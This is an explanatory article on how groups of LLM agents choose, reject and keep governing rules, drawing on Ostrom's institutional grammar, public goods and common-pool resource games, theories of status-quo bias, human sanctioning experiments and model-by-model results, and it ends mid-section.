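# How groups of AI agents choose, reject and keep their institutions

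## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to choose an institution?

Institution choice means any decision by the members of a group to adopt, reject, change or keep the rules that govern them. Here the members are LLM agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text, repeatedly observes, decides and acts, usually with a memory and tools. Agents that work alongside each other need rules about who may do what, and researchers have begun to let them choose those rules themselves. The agents may join one arrangement or another, draft laws and vote on them, elect leaders, or leave things as they are.

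Agents now work in large teams. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper, points out that these agents share tools, finite resources and decision authority, which makes free-riding and over-use possible. Whoever deploys such a team also designs its institutions. In the experiment behind *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing only the rules, and not the agents' preferences or payoffs, altered the collective outcome.

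### How agents share a world

A model on its own only gives answers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an LLM agent as a model plus a harness, the software that passes observations to the model, stores its records, carries out the actions it picks and checks the results. When agents choose an institution, the harness matters about as much as the model, because it determines what an agent can see before a vote and what it can look up about the previous vote.

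*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) formally describes the steps in an agent's turn: the agent observes its surroundings, retrieves memories if it needs them, runs the model and acts. The action changes the surroundings for the next turn, whichever agent takes it, so agents can affect one another without exchanging messages.

Some of these worlds are very bare. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents play a 15-round game and cannot send messages. Each sees its own last five rounds and an anonymous record of what everyone did. The labels on the record change every round, so an agent cannot tell which of the others punished it last time. At the other extreme, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-day simulation of a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The tools let an agent walk somewhere, send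 a message, write a diary or punch a neighbour. Each agent has three memories: a timestamped log of events, diaries that it writes and rereads, and a record of its relationship with every other agent. Some tools work only in certain places. The software lets an agent draft a proposal or vote on one only at the town hall, whatever the agent argues.

A run is one complete play of a simulation from its starting conditions. Two runs with the same agents and the same rules can end differently because a model's output is partly random.

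### Institutions, and rules for changing rules

An institution is a set of shared rules about who may do what, who decides, and what happens to those who break the rules. Much of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. She defined institutions broadly, as the prescriptions people use to organise repeated interactions. She and Sue Crawford then sorted those prescriptions by their grammar, a scheme McGinnis (2020) explains in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*. "Agents catch ten fish a round when the lake is full" is a strategy, which states the actor, the action and the conditions. "Agents must not catch more than ten" is a norm, because it adds a duty. It becomes a rule when it also includes an "or else", a penalty that somebody is responsible for imposing.

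Among LLM agents, how the "or else" is enforced depends on whether a rule is written as text or code. An agent can ignore a rule that exists only as a line of text in its instructions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents instead write their laws as short Python programs, and once they enact a fine, it is automatically deducted from the offender's account.

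Ostrom also distinguished three levels of choice. Operational choices are everyday ones, such as how much to fish today. At the collective-choice level, members make and change the rules that govern these everyday choices, for instance by voting for a catch limit. Constitutional choices determine how collective choices are made, including who can vote, who can propose rules and how many votes a proposal needs. A group can be free to choose at one level but not at the next. In the simulated town, the agents make their own laws, but Akkil and colleagues fixed the approval threshold at 70% of votes.

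AI papers use the word "constitution" in several ways. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a constitution is a list of behavioural rules in order of priority, most of which Ostrom would have placed at the operational level. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) keeps the older sense from political economy, in which people choose the rules for later decisions before they know what their own positions will be. Agents in an experiment may therefore amend a "constitution" without making a constitutional choice.

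### Two games

Most of the experiments use one of two games. In a public goods game each player receives some money and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. A player's payoff is

payoff = (*e* − *c*) + *α* × (sum of all contributions) / *N*

where *e* is the money the player starts with, *c* is what the player contributes, *α* is the multiplier and *N* is the number of players. The dilemma arises whenever *α* is greater than 1 and smaller than *N*.

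In the game used by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven agents have 20 tokens each, and the tokens they put in the pot are multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each ends with 20. But a token in the pot returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the other six give all of theirs ends with 47.4, and the six get 27.4 each. Benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding.

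One remedy is a sanctioning institution, whose members can pay to punish or reward one another. In this experiment each member gets 20 extra tokens for this, so the published payoffs are 52 and 40 rather than the 32 and 20 calculated above. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the recipient. This remedy creates another dilemma, because each member would rather let others pay.

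The other game concerns a common-pool resource, a shared stock, such as a fishery, that collapses if members take too much. In McGinnis's account, it differs from a public good in that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. In Rehm's fishery, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. If together they catch 50 each round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and they can continue indefinitely. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80. Another catch of 60 leaves 20, which become 40, and if the agents take those, the lake is empty for good. They will have caught 160 units in three rounds, whereas catching 50 a round over the game's twelve rounds would have brought them 600.

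The games therefore put different pressure on a group that is still arguing about its rules. In the public goods game, a bad round costs the agents money, but each of them starts the next round with 20 tokens. In the fishery, the damage carries over to later rounds, so the group may pass a good law too late to save the fish.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest way for a group to choose an institution is for each member to move to the one it wants, without needing anyone's permission. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, each agent starts every round by picking an institution with sanctions or one without, and then plays with the agents that picked the same one. The design comes from experiments with people, 39 of which Dannenberg and Gallier (2020) survey in *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*. They call such an institution exclusive, because it applies only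 to those who chose it.

An inclusive institution binds everyone once the group has voted. In one of the surveyed experiments, groups of four people could choose only from three alternatives set by the experimenter: a punishment option, a reward option or neither. They voted until they were unanimous, and the result held for all ten rounds.

Members can also write the options themselves. In Rehm's fishery, the agents start each round by fishing, then talk and may propose laws. The software tests every proposal on a copy of the world. If a proposal is faulty, the software returns it to its author with an error message, and the author gets up to two attempts to repair it. The agents then vote on the valid proposals after seeing a preview of their effects. This vote is called ratification, the step that makes a proposed rule binding, and it requires a simple majority. The law then runs again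 in every later round, and the agents record a memory of what happened.

A group may also drift into a practice without anyone proposing it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of LLM agents with older multi-agent systems, mentions populations that came to strongly favour one convention although the individual agents had no built-in preference for it. With no vote to examine, a researcher has to infer the institution from the agents' behaviour, and it is often unclear whether there is any penalty for breaking it.

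Inaction has different effects under these routes. An agent that must pick an arrangement every round has to act even to keep the one it has. In the fishery, a law stays in force until someone writes another and gets it passed. So if agents rarely change their institution, they have chosen it repeatedly in the first case, but may simply have done nothing in the second.

### Adopting, rejecting and keeping

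A group adopts an institution when a new one becomes binding on its members or, where members move between institutions, when they join it. It rejects an institution when a valid proposal for one is put to a decision and fails. A law that fails the software check never reaches that decision, so it should not be counted as rejected. A group keeps an institution when the one it started with is still in force at the end of the run, whether members voted down every alternative or nobody proposed one.

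This is why approval and change need separate counts. A group might pass nine out of ten proposals, all of them about festivals and work rosters, and still have the voting system and property rules it began with. Someone looking only at its approval rate would wrongly conclude that its institutions had changed a lot.

### Three reasons why a rule survives

Institutional inertia is a group's tendency to end up with the institution it started with, whatever the cause. The members may think the rule is good and would choose it again if they were starting from scratch. They may want another rule but think changing it is too much trouble, or they may lack the votes. With ten voters and a 70% threshold, for example, six votes for a change are not enough. Or the rule may have an advantage simply because it is already in place.

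A group can keep an institution without status-quo bias, which is a preference for an option because it is the present one. If another option is labelled the present one, the preference moves to that option. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi, 2026) models status-quo bias in stalled reform as a switching cost, which simplifies the mathematics but merges two causes that need different remedies. Making it easier to switch helps members who want to leave but find it too difficult, but does little for members who favour the old rule because it is old. An arrangement can also survive without anybody liking it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), elected managers mostly stayed in office because several challengers split the votes against them.

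In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) isolated the effect of labelling an option as the current one. They asked students how they would invest an inheritance. In the neutral version, all four investments were new options. In four other versions, the money was already in one of the investments, a different one each time, and the text stated that the costs of changing were insignificant. Students chose each investment more often when it was the current one. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the original scenarios and found strong support for the bias in three.

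### Randomising the start

The same idea applies to groups. Suppose each group is randomly assigned to start under one of two institutions, A or B. All groups have the same models, instructions, payoffs and procedure for changing the rules. If 70% of the groups that start under A end under A, compared with 40% of those that start under B, then starting under A raises the chance of ending there by 30 percentage points. If only the merits of A and B mattered, the two figures would be equal. If no group ever changed its institution, they would be 100% and 0%. The average of the two figures, 55%, shows a slight overall tendency towards A.

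We can learn little about inertia from the final result unless it is split by where the players started. In an experiment with people that Dannenberg and Gallier describe, players were randomly assigned to a group with automatic punishment of free-riders or to one without, and could then switch every round. By the end, about 75% were in the group with punishment. If the two groups began at equal size, the starting group may have made no difference, with 75% of the players from each group ending up with punishment. It may equally have made a difference of 50 percentage points, with all of the players who started with punishment ending up there, along with half of those who started without it.

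A gap of 30 points still combines several causes, and separating them takes more experimental conditions. If the groups needed 70% of the votes to change anything, the researcher can repeat the experiment with a simple majority. If the gap then shrinks to 10 points, the threshold accounted for the other 20. The researcher can test the effect of a switching fee in the same way, by removing it. The remaining gap could come from status-quo bias or from experience. Agents that remember ten rounds under A know how A works but can only guess about B, so they can reasonably prefer A. To separate these two explanations, the researcher can tell half of the groups that A is the current arrangement and the other half that B is, before any group has used either.

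All this takes many runs, because each run yields only one final institution, however many agents take part. With 20 runs for each starting point, a difference between 70% and 40% is a difference between 14 runs and 8, and the 95% margin of error on the 30-point gap is about 29 points either way. With 100 runs for each, the margin falls to about 13 points.

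## What do theory and human experiments lead us to expect?

Groups of people often keep rules that serve them badly. Five explanations from economics and psychology are relevant here, and several can hold at once. Experiments with people show what happens when most of the obstacles to changing the rules are gone.

### A preference for whatever is in place

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's inheritance question, in which students chose among four investments, also shows how strongly people favor the current option. The researchers gave their questionnaire to 486 unpaid students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, and each student saw only one version of each question. When all four investments were new, 32% chose municipal bonds. That share was 47% when the money was already in municipal bonds and 21% when it was in something else.

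They then pooled the answers to six questions and fitted two lines:

share choosing an option when it is the current one = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

share choosing it when another option is the current one = 0.83 × neutral share

An option that half of the people would choose in the neutral version therefore gets about 59% when it is the current one and about 41% when its rival is. The two lines are always 17 percentage points apart. Unpopular options gain the most from being in place, compared with the neutral version. An option with a neutral share of 20% rises to about 34%, while one with 80% rises only to about 83%.

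A vote can magnify this bias. Suppose eleven members vote independently, by simple majority, between two rules that are equally popular in the neutral version. If each member has a 58.5% chance of backing the current rule, that rule survives about 72% of the time. It would win only about 28% of the time if the other rule were the current one. Being the current rule therefore raises each member's chance of backing it by 17 points and its chance of winning the vote by about 44 points.

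The bias also affects rules that consist of a number, such as a catch limit. In another question, students played a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. Students changed the allocation they inherited, but a difference of 200,000 acre-feet between the inherited figures still led to a difference of 47,000, about a quarter as much, between their own.

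One common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If two rules are about equally good, switching brings some advantages and loses others, and people give more weight to the ones they lose. Xiao and colleagues also point to regret, which people often feel more strongly after a bad outcome they caused by acting than after one they allowed by doing nothing. They raise a doubt about the design too, because in a question about job offers, students who already worked at one of the colleges may have assumed they knew more about it than the text told them. Preferring the familiar job would then be sensible caution.

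### Not knowing who will gain

A group can reject a good reform even if none of its members is biased. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that majority voting and uncertainty about who will benefit are enough for this to happen.

Take 100 voters and a reform that 40 of them know will bring them a gain of 1. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of the 60 knows which group they are in. Each of them therefore expects

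(20 × 1 + 40 × (−1)) / 60 = −1/3

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Had it passed, 60 people would have gained and 40 would have lost, for a total gain of 20. Everyone may know these totals in advance, and the vote still comes out the same way. Nor do the voters have to dislike risk, since they simply vote for the higher expected payoff.

Uncertainty can also help a reform pass. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, scaled to 100 voters, 10 know that they will gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 90 expects a small gain of about 0.015, so everyone votes yes. The 70 losers then learn that they are worse off and can repeal the reform at the next vote. After a rejected reform, however, nobody learns anything, so the next vote has the same result. Over time, this asymmetry favours the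 old rule.

Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policy. A comment on their article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds another reason why an adopted reform may last. Once it is in force, people move into the activities it rewards and then vote to keep it, even if they would have voted against it beforehand with full knowledge of its effects.

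A trial period doesn't help the reform pass in the first example if voters think ahead. The 60 uncertain voters can foresee that, after the trial, 60 winners will vote to make the reform permanent. Each uncertain voter still has a two-in-three chance of losing, so they vote against the trial as well. Compensation works better. If every winner pays 0.8 into a fund and the fund pays 1.2 to every loser, all 100 voters end up 0.2 better off, so all of them should vote yes, provided they believe the winners will pay.

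### The cost of switching

Changing a rule takes effort. Someone has to draft the new one, persuade the others and learn to live under it. A simple way to model this is to subtract the cost from the gain and let people make mistakes. Eshaghi Gordji, Berahman and Eshaghi (2026), in *Strategic Inertia and Institutional Change*, use a logit rule, which turns a difference in payoffs into a probability. For a choice between an old rule and a new one it gives

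P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*(*D* − *k*)))

where *D* is the gain from switching, *k* is its cost and *L* measures how sensitive the person is to payoffs. With *L* = 1 and *D* = 2, the probability of switching is 0.88 when switching is free. It falls to 0.50 when the cost is 2 and to 0.27 when the cost is 3.

At *L* = 0, a person ignores payoffs and switches half the time. As *L* grows, the choice becomes more predictable. With *L* = 5 and *D* = 2, a person nearly always switches if switching is free, but does so less than 1% of the time if it costs 3. The break-even point is where the gain *D* equals the cost *k*, whatever the value of *L*. Smarter members therefore don't remove inertia that comes from a real cost. When the cost exceeds the gain, they keep the old rule more reliably than careless members do.

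The cost matters more when a new rule needs a large majority to pass. Suppose ten voters decide independently and seven must vote yes. If each votes yes with a probability of 0.88, the rule passes about 98% of the time. At a cost of 2, each voter is as likely to vote yes as no, and the rule passes only 17% of the time. At a cost of 3, it almost never passes.

The gain from switching may also depend on what others do. In one example from Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues, two players each earn 6 if both keep the old practice and 7 if both adopt the new one. A player who switches alone gets 2, and a player who stays behind alone gets 1. Switching therefore gains a player 6 if the other switches too and loses 4 if not. Even with no switching cost, it raises a player's expected payoff only if the chance that the other will switch is above 40%. A binding vote removes the risk of switching alone because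 both players move together. But the gain is then only 1, so a switching cost of 1.5 would still outweigh it.

Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues compare two ways to get people to give up the old practice. A tax on it adds to *D*, so a large enough tax makes switching likely, but under the logit rule some people will keep the old practice at any finite tax. A ban removes the option, so the switching cost no longer matters. This favours bans if whoever imposes one knows that the new practice is better. In the model, the new practice is better by assumption, but the members of a real group usually disagree about which practice is better.

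### Fear of what comes next

Members may like a reform and still vote against it because of the later changes it would make possible. In *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* (2020), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin argue that today's choice of institution determines who has power tomorrow, and those people may then make changes that today's voters do not want.

Suppose three founders of a group of ten hold all the votes and each earn 5 per round. If they gave everyone a vote, the group would work better and each founder would earn 7. But the seven new voters could then cut each founder's earnings to 3. If they did this after one round, a founder would earn 7 + 9 × 3 = 34 over ten rounds, compared with 50 under the original rule. So the founders keep the original rule, even though everyone, including them, would prefer the reform without the later cut.

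Whether the founders gain depends on when the second change comes. If they could count on earning 7 for at least six rounds before it, they would come out ahead with 54 or more. Guaranteeing their share for that long would therefore be enough to win them over, as long as the new majority could not cancel the guarantee. The compensation fund has the same problem, where people reject a good bargain because nobody can make the other side keep it.

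Acemoglu and colleagues think most institutions are constantly changing, but that earlier choices shape the direction of change. They call this path-dependent change. Two groups that start under different rules may both abandon them and still end up with different institutions. A researcher who counts only the groups that kept their first institution would miss this effect of the starting point.

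### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

The last explanation concerns the voting rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) asked which approval thresholds would last if members could use them to vote on changing the threshold. They call a threshold self-stable if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it under that same threshold. A threshold of seven votes, for example, is self-stable as long as no other threshold has seven or more supporters.

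Members in this model do not yet know which proposals will come up, only how likely they are to favour change. They want the group to decide their way as often as possible. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, four of ten voters are cautious and have a 1% chance of supporting any given change. The other six are keen and have a 99% chance of supporting it. The keen voters want a threshold of four. If only three people support a change, they are almost certainly all keen voters, so each keen voter is slightly more likely to oppose the change than to support it. If four people support it, each keen voter has nearly a two in three chance of being one of them. By similar reasoning, the cautious voters want a threshold of eight.

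Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable. At eight, the six keen voters would like to lower the threshold but lack the votes. At seven, the four cautious voters would like to raise it but also lack the votes. A simple majority, six votes out of ten, is not self-stable because the six keen voters can lower the threshold to four. The four cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it to eight, where it stays. Keen voters who foresee this would rather leave the threshold at six, so a rule that is not self-stable can survive because voters fear the next change.

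Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Barbera and Jackson describe a group of five voters. Three support change with probability 1/2, and the other two with probabilities 3/8 and 3/16. When the threshold is three votes, the first three voters lower it to two. The two more cautious voters then have enough votes to raise it back to three. The group could alternate between the two thresholds forever without anyone changing their mind.

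When all members are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is self-stable, and in a group with an odd number of members it is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even if every member is very conservative, because voters care about their chance of being on the larger side, and in a group of similar people that chance is always better than even. People want a higher threshold because members differ from each other, rather than because they are cautious.

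Many constitutions avoid the problem by setting a separate threshold for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing that rule takes unanimity. Requiring two-thirds to change it is not always enough. In a group of 16 with eleven keen voters and five cautious ones, the eleven want a threshold below a simple majority and have the two-thirds they need to get it. A voting rule is especially fragile when the threshold for changing it is lower than the threshold it sets. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%.

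The model leaves out a good deal, including who decides what comes to a vote and whether members' preferences move together.

### People who move between groups

The best-known human experiment on institution choice removes most of these obstacles. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had people play a public goods game for 30 rounds in groups of 12. Every player began each round by choosing an institution with or without sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later gave LLM agents the same choice and the same payoffs.

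Players could switch institutions for free and without a majority's agreement, and they could switch back in the next round. Before choosing, they saw the average contributions and earnings under both institutions. The rules of each institution never changed, so players did not have to worry about the rules changing after they switched.

Only 37% of the players chose sanctions in the first round, but 93% did by the last. In that round, players with sanctions contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few without sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

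The sanctions worked because a few punishers were enough. If all twelve players have chosen sanctions, a player who contributes all 20 tokens gets back 1.6/12 of each one and so loses about 17.3 tokens. If six others each spend one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, three for each token spent, and contributing becomes the better choice. In the 2006 experiment, about 22% of the high contributors punished low ones. Once nearly everyone contributes, hardly anyone is left to punish, and members earn close to the maximum of 52 tokens.

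In the first round, players with sanctions contributed more than those without but earned less, 39.2 tokens compared with 44.3. They were paying for punishments that had not yet changed anyone's behaviour. Someone who judged the institutions by first-round earnings would have left the one that later paid best.

### Seven laboratories repeat the experiment

The 2006 study had only 84 participants in seven groups, all at one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities, using the original software and instructions. Each laboratory ran twelve groups of twelve. Before collecting data, the researchers set three criteria for a successful replication, all based on the last round. At least 75% of participants had to choose sanctions, including a majority in significantly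 more than half of the groups. Contributions and earnings each had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without.

| | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Last-round earnings with sanctions | Last-round earnings without | Met all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 37% | 93% | 51.4 | 41.9 | |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 | 41.8 | yes |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 | 42.0 | yes |
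| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 | 41.3 | no |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 | 41.3 | yes |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 | 40.8 | yes |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 | 41.4 | no |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 | 41.2 | yes |

Five laboratories met all the criteria. Warsaw missed only the one for earnings, where the difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. In Oxford, which also fell short, only 64% of participants chose sanctions in the last round, hardly more than in the first, and they earned just 1.3 tokens more than those without sanctions. They contributed far more, 14.4 tokens compared with 2.2, but this was less than participants with sanctions contributed in every other laboratory except Valencia, where few chose them. Because the advantage in earnings was so small, the others had little reason to join.

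In Valencia, participants with sanctions earned less than the others until about round 10, twice as long as elsewhere, yet 92% of participants had sanctions at the end. Seeing that others earned more with sanctions cannot fully explain this, because 69% chose sanctions in the first round, before anyone had seen any results.

The initial reluctance to choose sanctions seen in 2006 did not replicate. In all seven laboratories, more than half of the participants chose sanctions in the first round, though the preference was statistically significant only in Valencia and Zurich. Participants with sanctions again earned less than those without in the first round. The gap was 8 to 11 tokens, larger than in 2006, but most groups overcame this early loss.

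The participants all came from the laboratories' usual pools in Europe and faced the same prices for punishment and reward. Lo Iacono and colleagues therefore warn against extending the result to other cultures, and they leave open how expensive punishment can become before the advantage disappears. The experiment also does not measure inertia, because participants did not start under an assigned institution and so had no inherited rule to keep.

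### People who vote on sanctions

A vote binds everyone, including those who dislike sanctions. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) studied a case between voting and moving. Players could join an organisation that would make its members contribute, but it took effect only if everyone who had joined agreed. These organisations raised cooperation. Still, the players who had joined often refused to activate one that would have benefited them, because outsiders would have earned more than they did without contributing.

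Which sanctions groups adopt, if any, depends on how well the sanctions work and what they cost. *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, by Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, reviews several experiments on this choice. In Sutter, Haigner and Kocher's experiment (2010), groups chose punishment or rewards over having neither when these were effective enough, and they tended to prefer rewards. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) offered automatic fines for a fixed fee, punishment by peers, or no sanctions. People preferred the fines when the fee was low and the fines were large enough to deter free-riding. When the fee was high, they often chose punishment by peers instead, even though the fines would still have paid off. In both studies, groups cooperated more under a rule they had chosen.

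Cobo-Reyes and colleagues ran an experiment that combined voting with moving between groups. They put ten people into two groups of five for 30 rounds, one with fines and one without. Each person earned more from the common pot in the group where they had started, so those who left earned less from it. Where fines applied, everyone paid 15 tokens a round and lost 80% of whatever they kept for themselves. In half of the sessions people could only move, and in the other half they could also vote on their group's rule every five rounds, starting in round 6.

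By the end, 62% voted for fines, a modest majority given the payoffs. If all five members of a group are in their starting group and contribute their 50 tokens, each earns 97.5 with fines. If nobody contributes and there are no fines, each earns 50. A voter who trusts the others might still vote against fines, because full contributions without them would bring each member 112.5. The vote also reduced migration, as many people no longer had to leave to get the rule they wanted. On average, 83% played in their starting group when they could vote, and less than 73% when they could not.

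The experiment in *Voting on Sanctioning Institutions in Open and Closed Communities*, by Cobo-Reyes, Katz and colleagues, comes closest to measuring whether people keep the rule they have, because every group started under the same one. Groups of five played five rounds with peer punishment, then voted every five rounds on whether to keep it or replace it with a system of fines that cost each member 5 tokens a round. In some sessions people had to stay in their groups, and in others they could move.

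In the closed groups, peer punishment received 84% of the votes in the last three ballots where early contributions had been above the median, but only 33% where they had been below it. People kept their starting rule if it had worked for them and otherwise mostly wanted to replace it.

This loyalty looks more like good judgement than bias. Under the fines, each member does best by contributing everything, and earns 75 tokens. Under peer punishment, members of a group that contributes *c* tokens on average and never has to punish anyone earn 50 + 0.6*c* each, which is more than 75 when *c* is above about 42 of the 50 tokens. A very cooperative group therefore loses by switching to fines. But the voting pattern stayed the same when the researchers set the cutoff for a cooperative group at an average contribution of 30 or 35 tokens, so some loyal groups may have given up a few tokens a round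 by keeping peer punishment. The experiment cannot show how much of the loyalty came from peer punishment being the first rule, because no group started with fines.

When people could move between groups, support for peer punishment fell to 54% in the groups that had cooperated well and rose to 46% in those that had not. A group that relies on its members' habits has reason to worry about newcomers who don't share them, but fines work on newcomers too.

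### The human pattern

It is well established that people in these experiments move to sanctions over time. The usual summary adds that they are reluctant at first, but that is not well established. Across the replication's seven laboratories, the average share of people choosing sanctions rose from 58% in the first round to 85% in the last, a smaller change than in 2006. An LLM agent that chooses sanctions straight away is therefore doing what most people in the replication did, while one that still avoids them after many rounds is doing what only about 15% of people did in the last round.

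The results of votes are less uniform. In an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009), reviewed by Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, groups increasingly allowed punishment as they gained experience, but only of low contributors. This resembles the migration, except that members narrowed the rule as they adopted it. In other groups, a satisfied majority kept peer punishment to the end. Whether people change their institution seems to depend heavily on how the first rounds went and on whether they can see how others are doing under a different rule.

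## When LLM agents can move between ready-made institutions, which do they pick?

Which institution agents pick depends mostly on the model. Between January and March 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave seven models the choice that people had faced in the 2006 experiment, between a group with sanctions and one without. All seven agents in a run used the same model. Llama-3.3-70B agents chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time, while o1-mini agents chose it only 28% of the time. o1-mini is an early reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

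### Did money alone favour sanctions?

The published payoffs, 52 tokens a round with full cooperation and 40 with none, include the 20 extra tokens for rewards and punishments. If agents in the group without sanctions did not get these tokens, they would earn only 20 when nobody contributed. Even an agent with no interest in sanctions would then have a good reason to join the sanctioning group, because of the extra tokens.

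The paper is inconsistent about whether agents in the group without sanctions also received the extra tokens. Its description of the game gives these tokens only to members of the sanctioning group, and so does an alternative set of instructions that the researchers used to check their results. But a sample of the record that agents saw lists an agent in the group without sanctions that contributed 5 tokens, earned 27 in the first stage of the round and got another 20 in the second. An o1-preview agent also noted that free-riders in that group received 40 tokens every round.

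The average earnings settle the matter. Each contributed token costs its giver 1 and returns 1.6 to the group, a net gain of 0.6. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while punishments destroy them. If every agent gets 40 tokens a round, average earnings can therefore be no higher than

40 + 0.6 × average contribution

Both groups must have received the extra 20 tokens, so money alone did not favour the sanctioning group. The o1-mini agents contributed 5.4 tokens on average, which means they could have earned at most 43.2 on average with the extra tokens included. They chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time. If that choice had meant losing the extra tokens, they could have earned at most 28.8, but they actually earned 39.8. In the first round, some agents may have thought the sanctioning group offered more money, because the instructions described the second stage as existing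 only in that group. From the second round on, they could see what everyone had earned.

Group size affects the payoffs too, because each institution has its own pot. For each token it contributes, an agent gets back 0.23 tokens in a group of seven, 0.8 in a group of two and 1.6 on its own. By the payoff formula, a lone agent that contributes all 20 tokens earns 52, as much as a member of a fully cooperative group. One o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14, but wrongly concluded that contributing everything was best whatever the others did.

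### The choices, model by model

The first four models in this table are standard LLMs, and the rest are reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini appears three times because the researchers tested it at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Chose sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average earnings per round | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
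| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

The researchers ran most of these groups five times, but could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort, so each of those two rows describes a single group that may not be typical.

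Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate less, and the contributions in the table support this. The choice of institution differs less clearly between reasoning and ordinary models. The only agents that chose sanctions every time used a reasoning model, o3-mini at medium effort, but the same model at low effort chose them less than half the time. GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, chose them 59% of the time. The averages also don't show how choices varied between runs. A figure of 43% could come from groups that split roughly evenly in every run, or from some runs in which nearly everyone chose sanctions and others in which hardly anyone did.

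The paper compares these shares with the 92.9% of people who chose sanctions in the last round of the human experiment, but the models' shares are averages over all 15 rounds, and the human average over the whole game was lower.

The researchers also changed the multiplier, the strength and cost of punishment, and the number of tokens, one at a time, for Llama and o1-mini. Llama agents chose sanctions at least 99% of the time under every variation. o1-mini agents chose them between 12% and 51% of the time, but each variation had only one run, so part of that range may be chance. When the researchers described the game as a community project, with "independent" and "accountable" groups, o1-mini agents chose sanctions as rarely as before, but their free-riding rate fell from 69% to 46%.

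### Most groups that liked sanctions chose them at once

The models that favoured sanctions mostly started with them, whereas people moved to them over many rounds. Each model made 525 choices, from five runs of seven agents over 15 rounds. Llama agents chose the group without sanctions in only 2 of these, DeepSeek-V3 agents in 8 and GPT-4o agents in 13. Even if all of these exceptions came in the first round, when each model made 35 choices, 94% of the Llama agents, 77% of the DeepSeek agents and 63% of the GPT-4o agents would have started with sanctions. In the human replication the average was 58%.

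Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns by how their contributions changed over the game, and the models' choices of institution broadly followed the same patterns. The four ordinary models became more cooperative. Three of them adopted sanctions quickly and almost unanimously, and the researchers identify GPT-4o-mini as the exception.

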